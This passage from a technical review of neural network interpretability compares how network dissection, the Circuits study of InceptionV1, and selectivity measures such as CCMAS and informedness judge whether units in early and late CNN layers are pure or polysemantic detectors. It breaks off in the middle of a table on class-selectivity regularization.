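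The ratio corrects for width but is biased against very wide layers. Such a layer soon runs out of new concepts to match, and each further unit for a concept it already matches lowers the ratio. In the talk slides by Zhou and colleagues, the two measures rank scene-trained networks differently for objects. AlexNet has 81 object units that match 40 different objects, and ResNet has 774 that match 84. ResNet has about twice as many unique object detectors, but its ratio is 4%, compared with 16% for AlexNet.

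Comparisons between layers are most informative when the later layer is no wider than the earlier one. This is true of AlexNet's conv5 compared with conv3, and of the last layers of VGG-16, which all have 512 units. In the later study by Bau and colleagues, the VGG-16 concept counts already given for conv5_1 and conv5_3 total 70 and 93, so the number of concepts and the ratio of concepts to units both rise by a third over two layers. That study used the strongest 1% of responses instead of 0.5%, so its counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

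In ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of units for an object and how closely those units matched it, as measured by their average IoU (a correlation of 0.08).

### The case that interpretability rises with depth

Zhou and colleagues conclude that "interpretability increases with depth". In its strongest form, the claim applies both to later layers within a network and to deeper networks. Each layer combines the outputs of the previous one, so later layers can represent more visually complex things, and training makes many of their units correspond to objects and scenes that people name. Deeper networks can carry this process further. ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

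Two results make it unlikely that the labels are accidental. AlexNets trained from different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Replacing conv5's units with random mixtures of them removed 80% of the layer's unique detectors, so a typical direction in the layer's activity matches a concept less well than a unit does.

The comparison between whole networks is the weaker part of the claim, because the networks differ in many ways besides depth. For example, the last layer of ResNet-152 is eight times as wide as AlexNet's. And if the networks are ranked by the ratio of unique detectors, VGG comes first.

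Depth alone does not produce object detectors. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNet-based networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as restoring colour to a grey image or reordering the scrambled pieces of an image. The conv5 units in these networks matched many textures but relatively few objects. The colour-restoring network had almost no colour detectors, as expected given that its input had no colour. These conv5 layers are at the same depth as the scene network's conv5 and have comparable receptive fields, so the difference must come mainly from what the networks learned to do.

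Training settings also affect which detectors form. Without dropout in its fully connected layers, an AlexNet trained on scenes had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors in conv5. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors. Accuracy stayed between 49.2% and 50.5% in all these versions, so a late layer that is less interpretable by this measure can support almost the same performance.

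A network that generates images offers another test because it works in the opposite direction, from random numbers to pixels. In a 15-layer generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues found the most object and part concepts in layer 5, whose units matched 19 objects and 41 parts. Object units therefore did not simply accumulate with each layer, or the last layers would have had the most. Their distance from the pixels seems to matter more than the number of layers before them, but generators differ enough from classifiers that the comparison is only suggestive.

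### Is 0.04 too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that even the best examples they show have an IoU of only about 0.3.

Very different units can have an IoU of 0.04. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, about 8% of the mask lies on the concept. If the concept covers 25 times the area of the mask, the whole mask can lie on the concept. Few people would call a unit with 8% of its strongest responses on lamps a lamp detector, but that overlap is still far above chance. A randomly placed mask covering 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of about 0.0025 with a concept of the same size.

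Results from the start of training support Freiesleben's objection. After only nine training steps, or about 2,300 images, MIT CSAIL lists 55 of AlexNet's 384 conv3 units as above an IoU of 0.04. Two "sky" units already reach 0.09. The weights are still close to their random starting values, so such units more likely respond to brightness or smoothness than to a learned concept of sky. In a barely trained conv4, 166 of 384 units pass the 0.04 threshold, a larger share than in the trained conv3 or conv5. These units match only 20 concepts, and a great many are labeled "grass".

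This problem affects the number of unique detectors less. Between an early and a much later stage of training, the number of conv5 units above the threshold rose only from 88 to 99, while the number of different concepts they matched rose from 29 to 61.

Freiesleben also argues that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the threshold for matching a concept. The talk slides contradict this, since in the scene-trained network 774 of 2,048 units (38%) pass for objects alone. His objection to the quality of the matches doesn't depend on how many units pass.

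Bau and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-ray networks, uses the same threshold for a similar reason. The absolute number of detectors depends on the threshold, but the aim is to compare models.

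This answers the objection for comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that the order of layers is equally stable. Bau and colleagues compared networks at their last convolutional layers, where objects are common in all of them. An early and a late layer match different kinds of concepts, with different maximum IoUs, so changing the threshold may affect one layer much more than the other.

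A rough calculation from the published unit lists shows that the size of the late layer's advantage depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.04, 13 of 96 units pass in conv1 of the ImageNet network and 99 of 256 pass in conv5 of the Places network, so the share of passing units is 2.9 times as high in conv5. At 0.015, 80 of the conv1 units would pass, so even if every conv5 unit passed, the share would be only 1.2 times as high. A threshold of 0.015 is too lenient for practical use.

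The order of the layers by number of unique detectors depends less on the threshold. Conv1 has 7 unique detectors at a threshold of 0.04 and 20 at 0.015, and would have only 21 with no threshold, while conv5 has 61 at 0.04. At a stricter threshold of 0.1, conv1 has detectors only for "veined" and "red", while conv5 has detectors for at least five concepts, including cars and mountains. Conv5 therefore matches a wider range of Broden's concepts at all these thresholds. This is partly expected from the dataset, however, since a layer that detected only colours and textures could match at most 58 concepts.

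### The cut-off on a unit's activity

The other threshold in the method, the 0.5% cut-off on activity, more directly affects the kinds of concepts that appear in late layers. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. More units received general labels such as colours and textures when the cut-off was looser, and fewer units matched objects when it was below 0.5%, because the masks became too small.

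Some of this follows from the arithmetic of IoU. If a looser cut-off expands a unit's mask from 0.5% to 4% of the dataset, the highest possible score rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for a colour that covers 9% of the dataset, but falls from 1 to 0.125 for an object that covers 0.5%. A looser cut-off would therefore favour colours over small objects even if the unit otherwise responded to both equally consistently.

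Zhou and colleagues defend the tight cut-off because it reveals specific preferences that a looser one would hide. In their example, two units match paintings and horses at 0.5%, but at looser cut-offs the best label for both is "brown".

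## The view that early layers are clean and later layers mix features: InceptionV1

Network dissection starts from a fixed list of concepts, whereas Olah's team started with a unit in InceptionV1, investigated what made it respond, and only then looked for a name. This work grew into the Circuits project, a series of articles on how units in one layer combine the outputs of units in earlier layers.

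The view that early units are clean and later ones mix unrelated things comes mainly from comparing examples in the Circuits project. The pure units that Olah and colleagues document best are in early layers, and the mixed units they document best are in later ones. None of their three central claims is about depth. They claim that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features appear in different networks.

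### The first five layers

The team grouped the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers by what they respond to. To understand a unit, they looked at its feature visualization, its top-activating images, the weights connecting it to the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. The receptive fields below come from applying the formula given earlier to the path with the largest filters.

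| Layer | Units | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Typical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | complex Gabors, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | object boundaries, curves, spirals, fur, small heads |

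Two groups make up 85% of the units in conv2d0, according to Dynamically Typed's *#37*, a newsletter issue about the survey. Gabor filters respond to an edge or stripes at a particular angle, and colour-contrast units respond where one colour changes to a roughly opposite one, such as blue to yellow.

A Gabor filter responds to an edge only if the light side falls on its positive weights. If the light and dark sides are swapped, the weighted sum is negative and the output is zero. Most Gabor filters therefore come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. In conv2d1, complex Gabor units add the outputs of both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is lighter. They also still respond if the edge shifts slightly. The inputs that activate such a unit can look different, but they belong together because all are edges at about the same angle.

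Units in conv2d2 combine neighbouring edges into simple shapes. About a quarter of them detect lines, and others detect tiny curves, corners or textures. The shape detectors also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. A line unit, for example, responds somewhat to a small curve that touches the line's path.

Units are more varied in mixed3a. Some respond to the absence of colour. Almost all their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so colour in the image suppresses them. Others detect triangles by combining lines, although later layers seem to use these units mostly to detect several edges at once. A unit's most obvious description may therefore differ from its role in the network.

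*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another group in mixed3a, fifteen units that the team did not expect to find. They respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. Each unit takes its input mainly from two clusters of conv2d2 units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, and the units differ in how they arrange these inputs. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar units about 30% of the way through the network. Broden has no label for this feature, so network dissection would miss it however cleanly the units detected it.

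Of the 20 mixed3b units with the largest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect object boundaries. These units combine changes in detail with edges and changes in colour, and they respond almost the same whichever side has the finer detail. The layer also contains detectors of parting fur and crude detectors of small heads, which seem too complex to count as low-level features.

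The team devoted whole articles to some units and spent only a few minutes on others. It describes its groups of units as ad hoc, and suspects that some are real and others merely convenient.

At least one grouping matches a division in the network. The filters of different sizes in an inception module form separate branches, and Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related units of mixed3b are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. If the curve-related units were scattered at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Similarly, all nine units of mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in a branch with 32 of that layer's 256 units. Such exact matches would be unlikely if the researchers had only imagined the groups.

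### The evidence for curve detectors

The curve detectors are the most closely studied units in the network. The team concentrated on ten of them in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels across, which is wider than the unit's receptive field, so each unit can respond only to an arc.

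Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these units really detect curves.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite a unit contain curves. |
| Dataset images | The strongest responses are to curves in the expected orientation, and moderate responses are mostly to imperfect ones. |
| Synthetic images | Drawn curves excite the units, while straight lines and sharp corners do so much less. |
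| Joint tuning | When an image rotates, one unit's response fades as the next unit's begins. |
| Construction | The weights from earlier layers form a recognizable method for detecting curves. |
| Use | Units in the next layer use the outputs to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. |
| Handwritten copy | Weights set by hand according to this method produce similar responses. |

Each check makes up for a weakness in another. For example, many of the dataset images that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 show clocks, but its optimized images kept showing curves, even when the procedure had to make them different from one another. If the unit responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, the unrelated thing would probably have appeared in the optimized images too.

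#### Labelling 800 images by hand

Nick Cammarata sampled images from the whole range of 3b:379's activity, taking the same number from each interval, and labelled more than 800 of them without seeing how strongly they had activated the unit. He sorted them into curves close to the unit's preferred orientation, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, imperfect curves, and images with no curve.

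The labels matched the activity well, and nearly all the unit's strong responses were to curves. But the unit responds positively in only 11% of cases, and most of these responses are weak. Strong responses are so rare that most images a person would label as curves produce a weak response or none.

The team attributes this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. If 3b:379 rarely responds strongly, mislabelling even a small fraction of the huge number of images with little or no response can produce more false curves than real ones. The team did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown how many curves the unit misses at each level of precision, because labelling errors could have dominated the result.

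They instead calculated how much each activity level contributes to the unit's average output, by multiplying the level by how often it occurs. If a unit responds at level 1 to ninety images and at level 90 to one image, that one image accounts for half of its output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output.

The other 45% comes from images labelled as unrelated or as curves in the wrong orientation. The team traced the responses to apparently unrelated images back to units in mixed3a and found faint curves in many of those images. This check isn't fully independent, because the curve detectors in mixed3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The tracing could therefore show a curve even where those earlier units had responded to something else. The true share of the output caused by things other than curves is probably below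 45%, but the labels don't show how far below.

#### Drawn curves and angles

Natural photographs seldom isolate one property, so the team drew curves and varied their orientation and radius separately. Some of these drawings activated a curve detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs. The detectors responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations, and colour and brightness made little difference.

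Angles were a harder test, because a unit that responds to any bent line is not a curve detector. The units responded somewhat to an angle when one of its sides matched the direction of part of the curve, and they responded more as the corner became rounder. This is consistent with a curve detector that responds partially to parts of a curve. The units also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge counts as a curve with an infinite radius.

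The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature barely visible to a person could change a unit's response by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in Gabor units as early as conv2d1. A unit can therefore be pure, in the sense of responding to one property, and still respond to it erratically.

#### The weights and the handwritten copy

A mixed3b curve detector has a 5 × 5 grid of effective weights for each mixed3a unit it draws on. For an early curve detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the larger curve, so a short piece of curve at any point along that shape increases the response if it runs in the right direction. For an early curve detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

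The team used this description to build a copy. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, without copying the trained values. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that the artificial curve detectors responded much like the original ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The copy handles colour and texture less well than the original. The copy shows that the proposed method is enough to produce the main behaviour, but it can't rule out that the original's many small, unexplained weights also do something else.

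The seven kinds of evidence make a stronger case for purity than an overlap score or a set of top images could, but only a few units have all seven. The team expected the curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. The ten main curve detectors make up about 2% of mixed3b. The claim that early layers are clean therefore depends on much quicker judgements about most of their units.

### Late units can be pure too

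The same methods also identify clear detectors in later layers. In mixed4b, unit 409 responds to dog heads. Its top-activating images alone can't show whether it detects whole heads, snouts or a fur texture found only on heads. Its feature visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which suggests that it detects whole heads.

Olah and colleagues trace a related circuit across four layers. One set of units detects dog heads facing left, another detects dog heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. A later unit combines the two and responds to heads facing either direction. It is multifaceted but still pure, like the invented dog-head unit from earlier. Olah also reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the detector's proposed role more directly than its top images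 do.

Some checks are harder to run on units in later layers. Researchers can draw thousands of curves with known angles to test a curve detector, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, and that model covers only some breeds, lighting conditions and backgrounds. Early units could therefore look cleaner than late ones partly because the tests for them are better.

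### The cat-and-car unit

The best-known evidence of late mixing is unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* first presented the unit in 2017 and described it slightly differently, as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

Olah and colleagues argue that the unit responds to cats and cars separately, rather than to a property they share, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes that could be eyes or headlights. The optimized images contain recognizable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the unit were responding to one shared shape, optimization would probably not have added whiskers to one image and bodywork to another.

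This is good evidence that unit 55 is polysemantic, but the unit is one of 832 in its layer. Olah and colleagues chose it as a clear example, so it can't show how common such units are. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives a broader impression, with pictures of every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b and a short comment on each layer.

| Layer | Comment on its units |
|---|---|
| mixed3a, mixed3b | textures, more complex in mixed3b but still local |
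| mixed4a, mixed4b | complex patterns and parts of objects |
| mixed4c | wheels, houses, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | more sophisticated concepts, and some units that react to several unrelated ones |
| mixed4e | many units that distinguish animal species or react to several concepts |
| mixed5a | pictures harder to interpret, but concepts often still quite specific |
| mixed5b | pictures mostly nonsensical, with few clear semantic ideas |

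The comments broadly support the view that mixing increases with depth, since units that combine unrelated concepts first appear in mixed4d. But the increase isn't steady, because units in mixed5a often respond to specific things, such as candles or traffic lights, even though they come after the mixed units of mixed4e.

Many of the combinations in mixed4e also involve things that look alike. One unit responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, both of which are round with something raised in the middle. This unit is polysemantic if judged by the names of the objects, but it could be pure if judged by shape. Cats and cars look much less alike, so unit 55, which responds to both, may be an extreme case even within its layer.

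The difficulty of reading the mixed5b pictures is weaker evidence of mixing than the two separate sets of images for unit 55. A nonsensical picture could mean that a unit mixes many concepts, but it could also mean that the optimization works poorly so far from the input.

### From a car detector to dog detectors

In another example, mixing appears between two layers. A unit in mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows near the top of its receptive field and wheels near the bottom. The next layer, mixed4d, has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the car unit connects to several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

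Unlike unit 55, this example shows the network separating cars from dogs, in mixed4c, before combining them in the next layer. If it had mixed them from the start, the reason might have been that it couldn't easily tell them apart. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are in some sense deliberate, meaning that training favoured the mixture even though a clean detector was available.

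The proposed explanation for why later layers mix features is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Units in subsequent layers can still recover a particular feature from the combined pattern of activity, as long as features that share units rarely occur together.

An invented example with four units shows how this works. Each unit outputs 1 for its own type of dog, and all four output 0.5 for a car. The next layer has a unit for the first type of dog, which takes the output of unit 1 and subtracts the outputs of the other three. Its car unit adds all four outputs and subtracts 1. Both units set negative results to zero.

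| Present at this position | Outputs of units 1 to 4 | Later unit for dog type 1 | Later unit for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of type 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The four units now store five features, and the next layer can separate them as long as only one is present at a time. When a car and a dog of type 1 coincide, the later dog unit fails to detect the dog. Two different types of dog at the same position would also cause an error, because outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the later car unit a value of 1, the same as a car. These errors matter little if such coincidences are rare. In a convolutional layer, features interfere only when they fall within the receptive field of the same position, so a photograph with a dog on one side and a car on the other may cause no interference.

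This works better in a large layer for a geometric reason. If each unit is one axis of a space, every feature is a direction in that space. A space with *n* axes has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. In the four-unit example, the dogs use all four perpendicular directions, and the car's direction is at 60 degrees to each. A feature spread evenly over 100 units would be at about 84 degrees to each unit's axis, so it would interfere much less with any one of them.

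The car circuit is also consistent with a shortage of units. In InceptionV1, the car feature loses its own unit between mixed4c and mixed4d even though the number of units rises from 512 to 528, so any shortage must come from an increase in the number of features worth storing. Olah and colleagues suggest that superposition saves units for more important tasks, but one circuit isn't enough to establish that this is why training produced the mixture.

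Superposition is one reason to expect more mixing in later layers. Edges and changes of colour occur almost everywhere in photographs, so early features would often interfere if they shared units. Cars and particular kinds of dog are much rarer at any given position, so they can share units with less interference. But depth matters in this argument only as far as it affects how often features occur together, and some early features also rarely do, such as curves in very different orientations.

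### Exceptions in the early layers

The double curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, are a possible exception to the view that early layers are clean. Each responds to curves in two very different orientations, while the layer's ordinary curve detectors respond to one. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to split one double detector mainly into two features that each respond to one orientation and a third that still responds to both. A double curve detector counts as polysemantic if its feature is described as a curve in one orientation, but not if it is described simply as a curve.

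Unit 44 of conv2d1, the second layer, is another example. The survey left it without a category, and Gorton describes it as quite polysemantic. It helps detect brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. These properties are all simple, but they are no more alike than many of the objects that late units combine.

The first layer, conv2d0, isn't especially clean either. The team calls its features "messy" because they are less perfect Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors than those in the first layers of other vision networks. They think training is the likely cause. InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and the training signal may have reached its first layers only weakly. If so, the messiness is weak evidence about early layers in general, though it does show that units close to the image aren't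 always clean detectors.

Curve detectors become cleaner with depth, at least as far as mixed3b. Those in conv2d2 respond to their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to the opposite one, 180 degrees away. This second response, called an echo, is still present in mixed3a but gone by mixed3b. Negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation probably help to remove it.

Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, responds to upward-facing curves and also, unexpectedly, to curves at two other angles. Dataset images suggest that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. A tilted rim contains curves in several orientations, which would explain the extra responses. A researcher who tested the unit only with curves could conclude that it was less pure than the detectors in mixed3b, when in fact it detects a more complex shape, a circle tilted in three dimensions.

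Many other units in mixed3b have no simple description yet. Some seem to be developing into detectors of animal body parts but still respond to many other things. Network dissection often labels units in this layer as weak object detectors, even where dataset images suggest a familiar low-level feature. The units without a simple description may be intermediate steps in a calculation, useful to the next layer but not matching anything a person would name. They shouldn't all be counted as polysemantic, but they don't fit the view that early layers are clean either.

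### No count by layer

The Circuits evidence for greater mixing in late layers consists of examples and general impressions, with no count of polysemantic units by layer. Olah's slides list "How widespread is polysemanticity?" among the open questions, along with whether it can be detected without a person inspecting each unit. The systematic survey stops at mixed3b, just before the layers with the clearest examples. Voss and colleagues note that they could not measure how specialized the branches of mixed4a are because they lacked a full taxonomy of that layer.

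Even complete figures for unclassified units would not measure how many units mix features. Two groups make up 85% of conv2d0, and some of the other 15% may be pure. A classified unit may also mix features, as the double curve detectors probably do.

The closest comparison by depth is the share of units the team felt it understood. Olah estimates that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% in the early layers. If this means 80% of the 1,056 units in the survey, they understood about 845 early units and 2,155 later ones, or roughly a quarter of the later units. The difference is large, but the team had also spent far more time on the early layers, which are easier to study because they are only a few steps from the image.

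## The view that hidden units are weakly selective under strict tests

Network dissection and the Circuits project both identify certain units as detectors of particular things. Gale, Martin and colleagues, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked how well such units would work as object detectors. They compared several measures of selectivity on the same units from the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet (the convolutional layer conv5 and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7). Units that were almost perfectly selective by some measures were poor detectors by others.

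The strictest standard, which came from psychology, was the "grandmother cell", a unit that responds more strongly to every example of one category than to any example of anything else. Members of the team had found such units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but only when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once. The team found none in AlexNet. A unit can fall well short of this standard and still be a useful detector, so the team also used measures that allow for degrees of selectivity.

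### Four measures

The team ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

Some of their measures come from signal detection, where a response above a threshold counts as a "yes" and any other response counts as a "no". For a class A, such as Monarch butterflies, recall is the share of A's images that get a "yes", and specificity is the share of all other images that get a "no". In the table, μ(A) is the unit's average response to images of class A, and μ(not A) is its average response to all other images.

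| Measure | Calculation | Result for unit 1199 of fc6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | largest share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | [μ(A) − μ(not A)] ÷ [μ(A) + μ(not A)], for the class with the highest average | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | images of A that rank above every other image ÷ all images of A | below 0.05 |
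| Maximum informedness | highest value of recall + specificity − 1, over all classes and thresholds | 0.82 |

The precision measure is modelled on Zhou and colleagues' annotation study, in which raters could give a unit any label that fitted, but here the label has to be one of the network's 1,000 output classes.

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds to Monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did.

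### The Monarch butterfly unit

Different measures of selectivity can give different results for the same unit, as they do for unit 1199 of fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, well above Zhou and colleagues' 75% threshold for calling a unit a detector. A very strong response is therefore good evidence of a Monarch. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset. The others are spread over the whole range of the unit's activity, and 72 do not activate it at all.

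A lower threshold includes more of the Monarch images. But Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99% of the images above it show something other than a Monarch. The informedness can still be 0.82 because Monarch images are so rare.

Suppose 92% of Monarch images and 10% of all other images exceed the threshold. Informedness is then 0.92 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.82. The table applies these invented rates to classes of different sizes.

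| Images of the class, out of 721,536 | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,241 (Monarchs) | 1,142 | 72,030 | 98.4% |
| 722 (a class of average size) | 664 | 72,081 | 99.1% |
| 360,768 (half the images) | 331,907 | 36,077 | 9.8% |

The unit separates the class from everything else equally well in all three rows, and only the size of the class changes. The published figures for unit 1199 put its share of false alarms at just under 99% at most, but the difference hardly matters. The study's use of "false alarm rate" in two senses matters more. In its methods, the phrase means the share of other images that exceed the threshold, which is 10% in this example, while in its results it means the share of detections that are wrong.

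Neither the 60 strongest images nor the informedness threshold gives a fair summary alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 measures by corrupting the labels of concepts that matched units well. A sound measure should score a unit lower when half the correct labels are removed, and also when random extra images receive the label. In the first test, a measure equivalent to informedness fell noticeably for only 64% of units, because a few missing labels barely change specificity when a concept is rare. In the second, precision among the strongest images did not fall for any unit.

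IoU and the closely related F1 score passed both tests. F1 is twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of all detections and all images of the class, so a perfect detector scores 1. Unit 1199 scores 0.09 when the threshold includes only its top 60 images, and about 0.03 with the invented rates above. A threshold in between would probably do better, but both scores are too low to call the unit a Monarch detector.

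The team also checked units that network dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs of which 300 showed buses. For the best of these units in a scene-trained VGG-16, 53 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the unit is highly informative about buses, but almost half its strongest responses are to something else. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the "bus" unit with the highest IoU had no buses among its top 100. These low counts may be partly due to ImageNet giving each photograph a single label, so that a bus in the background of a street scene counts as an error.

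### What people saw in generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize objects in feature visualizations. They generated 100 images for each unit, using a second network to keep the images realistic, and showed them in one grid. Five or six people looked at each grid and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. They had learned from practice examples to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

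| Layer | Units tested | Units for which at least 80% of people said "yes" | How often people's answer for those units matched the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Only about 11 conv5 units passed, whereas Zhou and colleagues used people's descriptions of real photographs and counted 59 object detectors in that layer of their object-trained AlexNet. The choice of test therefore changes the estimate about fivefold for essentially the same layer.

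Training forces each unit in the output layer to represent one class, yet about 40% of these units failed the test. Failing therefore doesn't show that a unit has no preferred object. If the test missed the same proportion of object units in conv5, the corrected figure would still be only about 7%. The true figure could be higher, however, because images for hidden units may be harder to recognize.

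Under these instructions, a unit that detected stripes without error would count as a failure, as would every curve detector in InceptionV1. The low figures for conv5 and fc6 mean that few units there produce images of recognizable whole objects, but they don't show that the other units are mixed or unreliable.

People's answers also often disagreed with the class that CCMAS selected, and for the conv5 units that passed, the two never matched. For unit 183 of conv5, everyone saw objects in the images and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most strongly showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor".

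### Class selectivity by layer

The CCMAS formula comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), who call the result class selectivity. For a convolutional unit, they average the activation map over all positions, then average the results over the images of each class. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit. They found that the index rose with depth in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

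The AlexNet results show a large rise between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, and little change afterwards.

| Layer | Average CCMAS, highest class | Average CCMAS, second-highest class | Highest precision of any unit (top 100 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The second column of scores shows a weakness of the index. A unit that is truly selective for one class should score much lower for the second class, but the two scores are almost equal in every layer. One fc7 unit scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans, at 14%.

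A unit can also score higher because it rarely responds. Most photographs produce no response in unit 1199, which makes its average for other classes very low. A unit that responds to only one photograph gets a perfect score of 1, even though it doesn't respond to any other photograph of that class. Some of the rise in score from conv5 to fc6 could therefore occur because units in fc6 respond less often.

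The index can be too low as well. Gale and colleagues construct a case in which all the strongest responses come from one class, but the score is only 0.06 because the other classes produce responses almost as strong. A signal-detection measure called *d*′ handles this better, because it divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the responses:

*d*′ = |μ(A) − μ(not A)| ÷ average of σ(A) and σ(not A)

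Here σ measures how much the responses vary within each group. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses *d*′ to find last-layer units that are selective for faces, places or tools. Like informedness, *d*′ does not depend on how common the category is, so a unit with a high *d*′ can still produce many false alarms.

A different index gives a similar trend. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues took up to 100 of the images that most strongly activate each unit and counted how many classes were needed to account for a fixed share of the activity. In VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, about 5% of conv3 units were quite selective, while more than half the conv5 units scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some units in early layers were exceptions, such as one in conv2 that responded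 to digital clocks.

The same study also measured colour selectivity in the same network. It was strongest in the shallow layers and fell with depth, whereas class selectivity rose.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity during the training of ResNet-50, whose layers form four large modules after an initial convolution. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first pass through the training images. Over the next few passes, it fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. In the trained network, selectivity fell with depth inside the first module, stayed about level in the second, and rose in the third and fourth.

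These profiles support the claim that class selectivity rises towards the output. They don't show that training produced every unit's class preference, because *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports object-selective units in conv5 of an AlexNet with random weights. That experiment compared only nine object categories and controlled brightness, contrast, size and position. A consistent preference among a few categories is evidently a much weaker property than reliable detection.

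### Raising and lowering class selectivity during training

If networks need class-selective units, forcing the units to be less selective should reduce accuracy. Removing a unit from a trained network can't test this properly, because the rest of the network has learned to work with that unit and other units may duplicate it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the quantity that training minimizes:

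loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

The average weights all the convolutional layers equally. A negative α penalizes class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be class-selective.

| Network and dataset | Average class selectivity, normal → reduced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | up 2 percentage points |
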